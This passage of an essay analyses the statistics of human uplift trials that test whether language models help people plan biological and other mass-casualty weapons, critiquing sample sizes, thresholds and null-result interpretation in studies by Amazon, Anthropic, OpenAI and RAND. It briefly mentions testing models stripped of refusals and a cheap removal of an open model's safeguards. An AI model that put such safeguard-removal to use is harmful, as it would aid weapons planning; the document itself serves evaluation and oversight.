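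Trials need many participants because people vary, and the formula allows for this variation, so it is a poor reason to give up on statistical power. With five people per arm, the Los Alamos trial could have produced a significant result in a two-sided test only if the arms had differed by at least four successes. A trial of that size is too small to test for uplift.

The claim about decisions is doubtful too. Whoever decides whether a model is safe to release needs to know whether it raised the success rate, and they can't learn that from a detailed description of ten people's mistakes. Gupta and colleagues, whose findings informed Amazon's decisions about safeguards and deployment, define material uplift as an effect that is both statistically significant and large enough to matter, in line with what they found in companies' safety frameworks.

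Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb for the size of the model arm, which is one divided by the probability that an attacker would give up after a failure. For a dedicated attacker with a 1% chance of giving up, that means 100 people. The reasoning seems to be that such an attacker would try about 100 times, so researchers should look for uplift that leads to success once in 100 attempts. But 100 people would have only a 63% chance of including at least one such success, and a 95% chance would take about 300. Testing 100 people who each try once is also very different from testing one person who learns from 100 failures. And if a success did occur, a trial without a control arm of similar size couldn't show that the model was responsible.

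Close observation finds things that success rates don't show, such as ChatGPT's mention of a red button that didn't exist. It is the better goal for a pilot, but large trials can also record conversations and mistakes, as Hong and colleagues did.

### Money, time and dangerous knowledge

The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, and only three had more than 1,000. A trial with the median number of participants, 110, has a minimum detectable effect of about 0.53 standard deviations if the researchers split people evenly and run one test.

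Detecting a doubling would take 500 to 640 people and cost about $6 million to $8 million, at the laboratory trial's cost of about $12,000 per person. Time limits a trial's size as much as money does, because more participants need more laboratory space or more months. Testing the next model would also require a new trial, and as one researcher told Paskov and colleagues, "You'd have to recruit a new group of participants."

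Simulated participants would be much cheaper than real ones. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) argues that studies could gain power by having language models generate extra responses at almost no cost. This reduces random error, but it can't correct for simulated people behaving differently from real ones, as the simulated patients in the Oxford trial did. A trial with ten thousand simulated novices could therefore give a very precise but biased estimate of the uplift real novices would get.

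Trials with hazardous tasks can spread dangerous knowledge, which limits their size in a way that medical trials don't face. This was one reason OpenAI kept its sample small. The company expected other developers' trials to add to the number of people exposed. If five companies each tested 500 people twice a year, they would expose 5,000 people annually. This risk is a good reason to use harmless tasks wherever possible, as both laboratory trials did. It is a weaker reason to run small trials with hazardous tasks, because a trial too small to inform a decision still exposes everyone who takes part.

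Companies could share the work. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that a consortium run one or more large trials, identify where models help people, and build tests of those points that developers can run on each new model without recruiting anyone. Researchers could also combine smaller trials if these used the same tasks and endpoints and published enough detail. Five trials with 50 people per arm would together provide roughly the 250 per arm needed to detect a doubling in the laboratory.

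Until then, researchers can at least state which effects their trials could have missed. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a study of whether talking to a language model changes people's values, had only 50 people in each group. It reports the minimum detectable effect at 80% power beside every null result, which takes one extra line.

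## Deciding in advance how much uplift matters

Statistical significance depends on the number of participants as well as the size of the effect. If the invented trial had 5,000 people in each arm instead of 32, a gain of 0.1 points out of 10 would be significant (p = 0.012), though it would hardly justify delaying a release. With 32 people per arm, a gain of 0.8 points was not significant. A company that promised to add safeguards whenever a trial found significant uplift could keep its trials small so that it rarely had to.

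A useful decision rule sets the measure, the size of effect that triggers action, the action itself and the response to an uncertain answer before anyone sees the results. Suppose a company decides that an uplift of one point calls for stronger safeguards. The invented trial gave an estimate of 0.8 points, with an interval from −0.2 to 1.8. The company would do nothing if its rule were to act only when the estimate reaches one point, but it would add the safeguards if its rule required the whole interval to lie below one point before it could go without them. The Swedish mammography trial used this stricter approach for interval cancers. The stricter rule also gives a company a reason to recruit more people, because a small trial's wide interval will usually cross the limit.

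### Amazon's study of four kinds of weapon

In a study covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Gupta and colleagues tested an unreleased Amazon model under one of the most explicit rules any developer has published. They invited over 7,000 people, of whom more than 2,000 registered. They refer to both 527 "red teams" and 527 participants, so each team appears to have been one person.

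Participants planned an attack as a character with a set budget and target, or, in the nuclear scenario, planned to smuggle material across a border. Each domain had three groups, mostly of about 45 people:

- the control group wrote a plan in a six-hour session with an ordinary search engine;
- the model group wrote a plan in the same time with the model;
- the crossover group wrote a plan without the model, then revised it with the model in a four-hour session on a second day.

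This allowed two comparisons, one between first drafts written with the model and all first drafts written without it, and another between the crossover group's revised plans and the same people's first drafts.

At least two technical and two operational experts scored each plan without knowing whether its writer had used the model. If their scores differed widely, another expert joined them. The experts judged each stage of a plan separately, on criteria such as accuracy, completeness and chance of success, then estimated the whole plan's chance of delivering a weapon and its chance of causing mass casualties.

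Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as "material" if at least one of these measures rose by 10% or more of its scale and the rise was significant after a Bonferroni correction. Both conditions had to hold in both comparisons. Before concluding that the model gave uplift overall, they also required it to give expert-level instruction, give practical technical instructions in most cases, and produce plans whose estimated chance of success exceeded a benchmark drawn from past plots.

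| Domain | Material uplift | Help rated expert-level or better | Estimated chance of success with the model | Benchmark from past plots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% | 55% |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% | 26% |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% | 7% |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% | 17% |

The estimated chance is the lower of the technical and operational experts' averages for delivering a weapon or, in the nuclear scenario, the material.

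Only the radiological domain met every criterion. Amazon then trained the model on examples aimed at the problem and updated its content filter. Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when they retested it, but they give no figures for the retest.

The benchmark from past plots is an odd test of uplift. It is applied only to plans written with the model, so it can't show whether people would have done as well without the model. It also sets the highest threshold for the types of weapon that past plotters most often used. More than half of the chemical plotters in the historical database used their weapon, so chemical plans raised concern only if they looked at least 55% likely to succeed, compared with 7% for radiological plans.

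The paper's group sizes add up to 531, not 527. It counts 67 experts but lists 46 technical and 32 operational ones, which fits only if the same 11 people graded the radiological and nuclear plans. A more important doubt concerns the one positive result. A table marks the radiological domain as having met the rule for material uplift, which required a gain in both comparisons. But the discussion mentions a significant radiological gain only in first drafts, and the list of next steps refers only to that gain. If the revised plans fell short, Amazon acted cautiously, on weaker evidence than its rule required, but it did not base its decision on the rule.

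### The cost of requiring two gains

Suppose the comparisons are independent, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

| Rule | False alarms | Real effects missed |
|---|---|---|
| One comparison must show a gain | 5% | 20% |
| Both must show a gain | 0.25% | 36% |
| Either may show a gain | 9.75% | 4% |

Requiring both gains nearly eliminates false alarms but almost doubles the number of missed effects. Amazon's comparisons share the crossover group's first drafts, so they are not fully independent. The true figures for Amazon's rule would therefore lie between the first two rows.

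The Bonferroni correction makes missed effects more likely still. A biological plan had five graded stages, which implies 29 measures. In the first-draft comparison, with 49 people using the model and 90 without it, correcting for 29 tests raises the minimum detectable effect from 0.5 to 0.7 standard deviations. The researchers had defined a gain of one point as large enough to matter. If scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, a true gain of that size on one measure would pass the corrected first-draft comparison only about 38% of the time. It would pass both comparisons about 20% of the time, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between a person's two scores. The rule as a whole is more sensitive than these figures suggest, because a gain on any of the 29 measures is enough.

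The same weakness makes passing a retest less reassuring. In this example, a model with a true gain of one point would pass an identical retest four times out of five even if the company had changed nothing. Passing should require evidence that any remaining uplift is small, which is a harder standard to meet than failing to detect uplift.

Requiring both gains is also questionable because they reflect different abilities. A model might help people write a plan but not improve one, or the reverse, and an attacker needs only one kind of help. In the chemical domain, the model improved the operational side of revised plans, but this result did not meet the rule. Gupta and colleagues warn that measuring only one kind of uplift could mislead, but under their rule, a gain in only one kind does not count.

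They had a reason not to rely on the revised plans alone, since the extra time may have improved them. The first-draft comparison doesn't have this flaw. Using only that comparison to decide the result, with the revisions as supporting evidence, would have been simpler and more sensitive.

Requiring a gain of 10% of the scale can also miss large relative increases in risk. Technical experts gave biological plans written with the model an average 7% chance of delivering a weapon. Even if plans written without the model had no chance, the gain on that measure would have been 7 percentage points, too small to count. A rise from 1% to 7% would not count either, although the chance would be seven times as high. A ratio, which Anthropic chose for its own trials, would detect such a change.

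### Claude Opus 4 and the limit of 2.8

Anthropic ran a trial of weapons planning before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model without refusals. Anthropic hired the participants through two contracting firms, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

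| Group | Average score | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic had decided in its analysis of the threat that the risk would be acceptable if the ratio was 2.8 or less, and significantly higher if the ratio reached 5 or the "raw uplift" reached 0.8. Every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure.

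Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, so it would have passed under a literal reading of the rule. But Anthropic judged the result too close to the limit to rule out that the model had reached the danger level it calls ASL-3. At that level, a model could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use such a weapon. The company released Opus 4 with the stronger safeguards designed for that level, and Sonnet 4 without them. Anthropic later called the decision precautionary because it could no longer confidently rule out such help.

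The trial was only part of the evidence. Deloitte's experts also questioned the models and found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon. Without human help, Opus 4 scored 0.83 and 0.72 on two long virology tasks. On these tasks, Anthropic treated a score above 0.8 as a sign of danger and one below 0.5 as reassuring.

Caution was the right response to such a small trial. Anthropic doesn't define the ± figures in its text. If they are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4's ratio runs from about 1.8 to 3.6. If they are standard errors, it runs from about 0.8 to 7.6. Both intervals include the limit of 2.8. If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been about 2.9, over the limit, even with no change in what the model could do.

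The case for releasing Sonnet 4 with weaker safeguards depends more on whether the unexplained figures are standard deviations or standard errors. Sonnet 4's interval is about 1.2 to 2.5 if they are standard deviations, which is below 2.8, but about 0.5 to 5.3 if they are standard errors. Anthropic also tested an early version of Sonnet 4 that it thought was probably less capable than the finished one. However, other tests showed Sonnet 4 well behind Opus 4, so the decision may still have been right.

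The limit of 5 had a different problem: no model could have reached it in this trial. With a control score of 25%, even a perfect score would give a ratio of only 4. If "raw uplift" means the difference between the scores, it could not have exceeded 0.75 either. A ratio threshold can miss uplift that matters when the control group does well, and a fixed difference can miss it when everyone does badly. Working through the extreme cases beforehand would expose both problems.

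Anthropic chose a better baseline. It measures success against what people could achieve with the tools available in 2023, which avoids overlooking a large total increase in capability because each step was small.

### How Anthropic's tests changed in 2026

Anthropic continued to test people, but its tests became less like trials.

| Test | People | Control group | Stated level of concern | Result |
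|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, weapons planning (May 2025) | 8–10 per group | Yes | Ratio above 2.8 | 2.53 |
| Mythos Preview, virology protocol (April 2026) | 12 with the model, 6 without | Yes | Fewer than 1.8 critical errors on average | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview, catastrophic scenarios (April 2026) | 10 | None described | One credible plan that owed much to the model | None |
| Mythos 5.1, defense against a crop disease (September 2026) | 5 teams | None | None stated | Generalists came close to specialists |

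For the virology trial, Anthropic gave biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. The protocols could contain up to 18 critical errors, any of which would make the procedure fail. People with Claude Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than the control group, so this is one of the few trials to find significant uplift among trained scientists. With six people in one arm and 12 in the other, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 standard deviations or more.

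Anthropic would have considered the result notable if people with the model had averaged fewer than 1.8 critical errors, however well the control group did. If the 18 possible errors were equally likely and independent, an average of 1.8 would mean that about 15% of the biologists could write a workable protocol, with no critical errors, compared with fewer than 1% at the observed average of 4.3. Anthropic points out that carrying out even a perfect protocol would remain difficult, which partly justifies waiting until that many could write one before raising concern.

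The catastrophic-scenario test is not an uplift trial in the sense used here, because Anthropic describes no control group. Graders instead had to judge how much of each plan was due to the model.

In February 2026, Anthropic adopted a new version of its safety policy that places less emphasis on whether a test rules a danger level in or out. By April it found it hard to say whether a model had reached the lower of its two current levels, which concerns help with known weapons. It applied strong safeguards anyway. This is reasonable, since a trial can't change a decision the company has already made on the cautious side. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic said its assessments showed a later model "could provide significant uplift" to a malicious actor. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company now releases one model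 in two forms. Fable, the public form, has strong biology safeguards, and approved organizations can apply for Mythos, which has fewer.

The higher level, which concerns new kinds of weapons, still depends on testing, and Anthropic changed its definition during the year. In April, a model reached this level if it could "significantly help" groups such as expert-backed teams create weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes. Anthropic acknowledged that, read very literally, this definition already applied to Mythos Preview and many other models, and said it would probably revise the wording. By September, a model had to be able to replace the rare human experts whose absence holds such a team back. The new wording may describe the danger better, but Anthropic cannot claim to have fixed the threshold in advance, because it narrowed the threshold after its models had arguably crossed it.

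According to its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic sometimes skips uplift trials when a model doesn't advance the frontier, because it considers a trial unlikely to change its assessment of the risk. This sensibly saves effort if an earlier trial of a similar model had a clear result. But the Mythos 5.1 tests relied mostly on expert opinion. Two chemistry experts rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero, meaning it offered nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search. Biology experts gave it a median score of 2 out of 4.

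In the crop-disease exercise, two teams included plant specialists and three had general biologists. Every team had the model and an expert in using it. The specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the groups apart. Anthropic concluded that the model had largely closed the gap in expertise. That may be true, but no team worked without the model, so the size of the original gap is unknown. Seven of nine participants thought they couldn't have finished the task without the model, but the exercise didn't test this.

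Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, in a similar way. In his commentary *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the graders' estimate that reproducing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model. Experts' guesses about what people could do unaided deserve caution, as the virologists' forecasts for the laboratory trial showed. No plan scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not reached the higher level, but he asked what number would have counted as reaching it and doubted that this method would detect when a model did.

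### Which developers still test people

In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* listed a trial for Anthropic but none for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. The list probably covered only recent models, because OpenAI and Meta had both run human trials in 2024.

Amazon has since followed Anthropic with a far larger study. The developer of Beam also compared people using its new model with people using an existing one. Neither OpenAI nor Google appears to have published results from a new human trial of biological uplift since then. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, a safety report on a model specialized for biology, rates the model High for biological and chemical risk, below the top category, Critical. OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2 Astra includes the simulated laboratory test described earlier, which the model carries out alone.

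Benchmarks and simulations are faster than human tests. Anthropic ran its human tests of Mythos Preview on an earlier version of the model because they took too long for the final one. The lack of a new human trial matters less when a company already treats its models as dangerous and restricts them than when it argues that a model is *not* dangerous enough to need a safeguard, because the evidence for that argument is largely benchmark scores and expert judgment.

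### What outsiders can check

Amazon and Anthropic both reported results that were inconvenient for them, which suggests that neither was determined to find no uplift. Amazon found uplift in its own model and delayed a broader release until it had dealt with the problem. Anthropic added safeguards even though its trial result, taken literally, did not require them.

But the developer still makes most of the choices. It decides how many people to test, how to grade them, how much uplift is too much and whether to publish. Hiring an outside grader removes only one of these choices. Deloitte, the outside grader in Anthropic's trial, updated its rubric between rounds and recalculated an older model's ratio as 1.53. The update may have been an improvement, but a limit of 2.8 doesn't necessarily represent the same danger under a new rubric. Outsiders also can't see how Anthropic arrived at 2.8.

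Gupta and colleagues published their rule, tests, group sizes and grading guidelines, so readers can find the inconsistencies in their numbers. They did not publish the retest results or name the model. They say they set their thresholds in advance but mention no public registration that would let readers confirm this. Four of the eleven authors work at Nemesys Insights, an outside firm, and most of the others worked at Amazon when they did the research.

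Anthropic gave the average scores and limits for its Opus 4 trial, but it did not state the exact group sizes, whether participants were randomly assigned to use the model, or whether the graders knew who had used it. It withholds some thresholds and results as too sensitive to publish, but shares its complete assessment with outside testing partners. Those partners may be able to check the work, but the public has to trust what they report, if they publish anything.

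Outside evaluators are not always fully independent either. METR (2026) assessed how well Mythos 5.2 could do AI research, not biology. METR did the work unpaid and drafted the summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. METR disclosed this arrangement, while readers learn less about how most of the biology tests were arranged.

Secrecy is justified for the tasks and the grading rubric, which could help an attacker, but it is much harder to justify for the rest. A list of about 30 participants' total scores, labeled only by group, would reveal nothing about how to make a weapon, but it would let anyone recalculate the ratio and its interval. A company could also deposit its decision rule with a government institute before the trial and publish it with the results. Doing so would have settled whether Anthropic's limit was 2.8 and whether Amazon's radiological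 result met the company's own rule.

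## What a result of no significant difference shows

The trials by Mouton and colleagues at RAND, by OpenAI, and by Hong and colleagues all found no significant difference on their main comparison. None of the three teams had announced beforehand how much uplift would be too much, so readers had to decide whether the results were good news. Many took them as proof of safety, and a few as a sign of danger.

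### The clinical rule

Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, objected to doctors calling a trial "negative" when it found no significant difference between treatments. The word implies that the trial showed the treatments to be equal, when it usually just failed to show that they differ. One of their examples was a trial of two treatments for internal bleeding that had 100 patients, although a reported calculation showed that it needed 1,800. Its chance of detecting the difference that mattered was 5%. The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, but their confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

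Their other example shows the harm this mistake can do. Of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack, only five had found a statistically significant benefit. Together, the trials showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22%, but doctors were slow to recognize this because most of the trials had looked like failures. *A review of high impact journals* (Hemming, Javid and Taljaard, 2022) found that misinterpretation of non-significant trial results was still common.

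Altman and Bland thought it usually reasonable to reject a new treatment until someone produces evidence that it works. They were less comfortable with treating a lack of evidence as a reason to do nothing about a possible public danger. Their examples in 1995 included the transmission of mad cow disease to people and a chemical in cot mattresses that some people blamed for infant deaths. Clear evidence was lacking for both at the time, so its absence could not show which danger was real. The British government announced a probable link between mad cow disease and human illness the following year, while later investigations did not support the suspicion about the mattresses.

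### How medicine tests for the absence of an important effect

Researchers can't prove that an effect is exactly zero, but they can show that it is too small to matter. The Swedish mammography trial tested for this in one direction, asking whether AI-supported screening was non-inferior, meaning not worse than standard screening by more than a set margin. An equivalence trial tests whether the difference between two treatments stays within a margin in both directions. An uplift trial would need only an upper limit on the effect, because the concern is that a model might help attackers.

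Researchers must fix the margin before the trial because afterwards they could always choose one large enough for the trial to pass. The confidence interval in the invented trial ran from −0.2 to 1.8 points, so the trial would fail with a margin of one point and pass with a margin of two. To have an 80% chance of ruling out a gain of one point, the researchers would need about 128 people if the model gave no uplift and about 500 if it gave half a point.

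When a trial is meant to show no difference, careless work can make it easier to pass. Anything that shrinks the measured difference between the arms has this effect, including contamination, refusals by the model and tasks that nobody can do. Medical researchers therefore look for evidence of assay sensitivity, which is a trial's ability to detect a difference if one exists.

An uplift trial could test whether it can detect a real benefit by adding a third arm whose participants get help that should work, such as an expert tutor. If the tutor didn't raise scores either, a null result for the model would be very weak evidence that the model doesn't help. None of the three trials had such an arm.

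### What the three null results rule out

For the RAND trial, the 95% confidence interval follows from the standard error and the multiplier for twelve scores:

−0.22 ± 2.24 × 0.457 = −1.2 to +0.8 points

The average plan written without a model scored 3.5 on the nine-point scale. The data are compatible with models changing that average to anywhere from 2.3 to 4.3. That range includes a modest gain but stops well short of making the average plan satisfactory. The combined figure also averages results from a model that often refused and one that usually answered. For LLM A alone, with four teams, the interval for the change in score runs from about −1.8 to +2.0.

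OpenAI gives no confidence intervals in its text, but its footnote about total accuracy allows a rough estimate of their bounds. If the footnote refers to the experts' gain of 0.88 points, and the test was one-sided at the 0.05 level, the standard error was at most about 0.52. The 95% confidence interval then lies between about −0.2 and 1.9. Most or all of it is above zero, so "no effect" is a poor description of that result.

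Hong and colleagues had planned to detect a rise in completion from 18.8% to 40.4%, a ratio of 2.15. Their interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial did not rule out the relative gain it was designed to find. It did rule out the planned absolute gain of almost 22 percentage points. People with models completed the core tasks 1.4 points less often than people without them, with an interval of roughly −10 to +7 points.

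The table shows round-number margins that each trial could have met if its researchers had chosen them beforehand.

| Result | Estimate | 95% interval | Margin it could have met | Gain it could not rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, viability | −0.22 points | −1.2 to +0.8 | 1 point | Half a point |
| OpenAI, experts' accuracy | +0.88 points | At most −0.2 to +1.9 | 2 points | 1 point |
| Hong and colleagues, completion ratio | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 | Tripling | Doubling |
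| Hong and colleagues, completion difference | −1.4 percentage points | −10 to +7 | 10 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

The last two rows use the same nine successes. The absolute result might reassure a government worried about many novices gaining the ability at once, but a government that expects a few determined people to try repeatedly would care about a doubling, which the trial did not rule out. Anthropic's limit of 2.8, set for scores on written plans, would be just above the interval for the ratio.

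### From "no significant difference" to "no effect"

Mouton and colleagues accurately wrote at the end of their report that, within the limits of their method, they "did not identify any substantial advantage" from a model. In a catalog summary, RAND wrote that the models "did not measurably change the risk", which is fairly careful, though the trial measured plans and not risk. In its newsletter of January 25, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), RAND told readers that existing models "are not capable of helping to facilitate or plan such an attack". Twelve plans could not establish that, so RAND's own staff were the first to overread the trial as proof of safety.

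Others repeated the stronger version. OpenAI's report, published six days later, credited Mouton and colleagues with concluding that language models "do not increase information access at this time", though they had not measured information access. The technology news site DailyAI told its readers "We're OK for now" and said ChatGPT would not tell them anything they couldn't already find on Google. It also reported that the trial had confirmed the view of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a prominent skeptic of AI danger. But LeCun had argued, in a November 2023 post, that a would-be attacker still has to do hard laboratory work. He may well have been right, but RAND's trial did not test this, because its participants did no laboratory work.

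The LessWrong post *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability* was originally titled "RAND doesn't believe current LLMs are helpful for bioweapons development". The person who changed the title thought it made no sense to attribute such a specific belief to a large organization. The new title fixed that problem but introduced the phrase "no effect". The day after RAND's announcement, Lizka (2024) reused the new title for an Effective Altruism Forum post, though the post's summary correctly described the plans as "statistically indistinguishable".

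The same thing happened with OpenAI's trial. *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs on viability*, a forum post from February 1, quotes the gains of 0.88 and 0.25 points. Its author acknowledged that the trial was too small to detect small effects and concluded that current models don't have a *strong* effect, which would have been a much better title.

Journalists' accounts varied more. The Decoder's *OpenAI explores how good GPT-4 is at creating bioweapons* accurately attributed the phrase "at most a mild uplift" to the company, but the company's summary was overconfident. Bloomberg, as Marcus quoted it, reported that GPT-4 posed "at most" a slight *risk* of helping people create biological threats, although the trial measured accuracy. DailyAI had found RAND's null result comforting, but its *OpenAI says GPT-4 could help you make a bioweapon, maybe* (2024) reported that there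 might be reason for caution after all. The "maybe" was fair, but the site had treated two null results from small trials as opposite findings.

Marcus gave the clearest example of reading too much danger into the result. He was right that the trial had not disproved an important effect, but he also wrote that experts "really do seem to be helped, in every aspect of development", although no difference on an individual task was significant. He doubted that significance would be in question with a larger sample. That assumes the observed gain is real, which a larger sample would be needed to test.

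Walsh gave the most balanced reading of the two trials. He treated them as a guide to future research rather than definitive answers, and pointed out that the same differences in scores could have been statistically significant with many more participants.

### A null result in the debate over open-weight models

The overreading most directly connected to policy concerned open-weight models. In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on communications policy, published a report on whether the government should restrict these models. Its chapter on weapons and cyberattacks, *Public Safety*, includes the claim that no current models, open or closed, "offer uplift on these tasks" compared with information on the internet.

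The footnote to that sentence doesn't support it and mentions only a possible counterexample, Google's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The agency cited the RAND trial nearby, to say that the difference between what open models provide and what people can find elsewhere "remains unclear". If the difference was unclear, the agency could not know that no model offered uplift. OpenAI had also published its own trial by then, in which experts who used GPT-4 without refusals scored higher.

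RAND's trial was particularly weak evidence about open-weight models, because Mouton and colleagues did not test any model without safeguards. NTIA's chapter cites research that removed the safeguards from one of Meta's open models for less than $200. A commenter on the LessWrong post made the same objection, saying that the results applied better to models people can reach only through a company's servers.

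NTIA (2024) recommended that the government monitor for new risks but not restrict the open models then available. According to PBS's *White House says no need to restrict open source AI for now*, the report's reason was that "current evidence is not sufficient" to justify restrictions. This wording is accurate, and the policy was defensible because open models also help researchers and small companies. But the policy raises Altman and Bland's question of whether a lack of evidence justifies inaction. NTIA noted that nobody can feasibly reverse the release of a model's weights. Waiting for better evidence is therefore riskier with an open model than with a chatbot that a company can withdraw.

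### How people read the laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues slightly overstated their result in both directions. In their discussion, they wrote that access to models "did not improve completion" of the core tasks, though they added in the same sentence that the small number of completions limited what the result could show. They also wrote that access "did improve cell culture performance". The faster completion of that task supports the second claim, but the difference in success rates among all participants was not significant (p = 0.059).

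They also described the average uplift per task as "likely modest" because their pooled analysis, chosen after the trial, put its upper limit at about 2.6 times, but a gain that large would not be modest. Elsewhere they were more careful, warning that their results may not be suitable for estimating "worst-case frontier risk".

The title of one reply, *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, presented the null result as a finding of no help, although its author wanted more research on experts and did not argue that the models were safe. The commentary *From Protocol to Pipette* contrasted uplift at a computer with uplift in a laboratory. Such contrasts are often mistaken, because one trial can reach significance and another miss it even when the true effects are the same.

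There is some evidence that models help novices more with answering questions than with laboratory work. Models multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 in the trial by Zhang and colleagues, and the odds of completing the core tasks by 0.78 in the laboratory trial. Given the reported uncertainty, a gap this large would be unlikely if the true effects were equal (p is about 0.02). But the trials also differed in participants, time limits and tasks, so the comparison doesn't show that laboratory work itself caused the gap.

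### The best case for the optimists

A null result can be informative. Perneger and Gayet-Ageron, in *Evidence of Lack of Treatment Efficacy Derived From Statistically Nonsignificant Results*, examined 169 null results on the primary endpoints of medical trials published in 2021. For each one, they calculated how much more probable the data were if the treatment did nothing than if it worked as well as the researchers had planned for. In 52% of cases, the data were over 100 times more probable if the treatment did nothing. They argued that research on such treatments should probably stop.

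The optimists of 2024 also had evidence beyond a p-value. RAND's confidence interval ruled out a large gain, and even at its upper end the average plan would still have had multiple flaws. The chat logs contained little useful help, plausibly because the task was beyond the models' abilities. Mouton and colleagues cited a study of business consultants in which a language model improved the quality of work by more than 40% on tasks within its abilities, but made people 19% less likely to reach the right answer on a task outside those abilities.

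Biological terrorism is rare. Mouton and colleagues counted 36 biological attacks in the Global Terrorism Database, about 0.017% of all attacks in it (their report prints 0.0001%), with a median death toll of zero. OpenAI found that step-by-step methods were already easy to find online. If dangerous information has been available for years and almost nobody has used it, something else is probably holding attackers back, such as a lack of laboratory access or skill. Better access to information would then add little danger.

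This was good evidence that safeguarded chatbots from 2023 did not greatly help people plan biological attacks. It was weaker evidence about what the models knew, since one of them refused so often. The low base rate offers limited reassurance because it describes attackers who had no language model. The main fear is also of a single attack far worse than any on record, and a median does not measure that risk.

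### How far a weak trial should move someone

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a model gives a dangerous uplift of a certain size, and a 50% chance that it gives none. A trial then finds no significant difference. If the model is harmless, a trial with the usual threshold gives a null result 95% of the time. If it is dangerous, the chance of a null result depends on the trial's power. With 50% power, the probability that the model is dangerous becomes:

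0.50 × 0.50/(0.50 × 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.95) = 34%

| Power to detect the dangerous uplift | Chance of missing it | Probability of danger after a null result |
|---|---|---|
| 39% | 61% | 39% |
| 50% | 50% | 34% |
| 80% | 20% | 17% |
| 95% | 5% | 5% |

The first row uses the laboratory trial's approximate power to detect a doubling. A null result from such a trial justifies somewhat less concern, but is far from enough to dismiss it.

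This calculation uses only the fact that the result was not significant. The estimate itself contains more information, which Perneger and Gayet-Ageron's method takes into account. When one hypothesis is no effect, their formula reduces to:

ln(likelihood ratio) = A²/2 − zA

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the data are with no effect than with the uplift of interest. Here z is the estimated uplift divided by its standard error, and A is the uplift of interest divided by the same standard error. In the invented trial, the estimate was 0.8 points and the standard error was 0.5, so z = 1.6. For a dangerous uplift of one point, A = 2:

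ln(likelihood ratio) = 2 − 3.2 = −1.2, so the ratio is 0.30

The data are about three times more probable if the uplift is one point than if it is zero, because the observed uplift of 0.8 is much closer to one. Someone who started with a 50% belief that the model is dangerous should now raise it to 77%, even though the trial produced a null result. Perneger and Gayet-Ageron found that 15 of their 169 null results likewise favored an effect over no effect. This reasoning is the fairest way to defend Marcus's concern about OpenAI's trial without treating the gain as established.

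The estimate in the laboratory trial fell on the other side of zero. The formula, applied to the logarithm of the completion ratio, gives a likelihood ratio of about 3.6 in favor of no effect over the planned effect. Someone who had given the planned effect a 50% chance would lower that to 22%. The RAND trial is strong evidence against a large uplift but weak evidence against a moderate one. Allowing for the small sample, its data favor no effect over a one-point gain by about 17 to 1, but over a half-point gain by only 3 to 1.

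These ratios assume that the trial measured the right thing. If there is a one in three chance that refusals or an impossible task would have produced a null result anyway, the ratio of 17 falls to about 2.7. The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues slightly lowered their median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak after learning the laboratory result, which seems a sensible response to evidence of this strength.

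### How long a null result lasts

A null result for a language model applies only to the models in the trial, whereas a drug that didn't work in 2023 will not work in 2026. Mouton and colleagues, whose teams used models from the summer of 2023, called it "an open question" whether their finding would last. When NTIA wrote in July 2024 about what "current models" could do, the models in the trial it cited were already about a year old.

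The null results of 2024 and 2026 can't establish what the models of late 2026 can do. Hong and colleagues added new models during their trial to keep it current, but the last, Claude Opus 4.1, arrived only four days before the end. Since then, Anthropic's trial has found significant uplift among biologists writing a virology protocol with Mythos Preview, and Rodriguez and colleagues have found that models from 2026 avoid several mistakes that caused the laboratory novices to fail.

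Even a model that never changes can become more useful as people learn to ask better questions and developers connect it to tools that analyze DNA sequences or run laboratory equipment. People can also retrain an open-weight model long after its release. Hong and colleagues warned that their results might not hold for models with such additions.

A finding of uplift usually stays valid longer than a null result, because later models are unlikely to be less capable than earlier ones. It can become outdated if companies strengthen safeguards or if people can get more help from the internet alone. But a government that relies on an old null result risks complacency, whereas relying on an old finding of uplift mostly risks excess caution.

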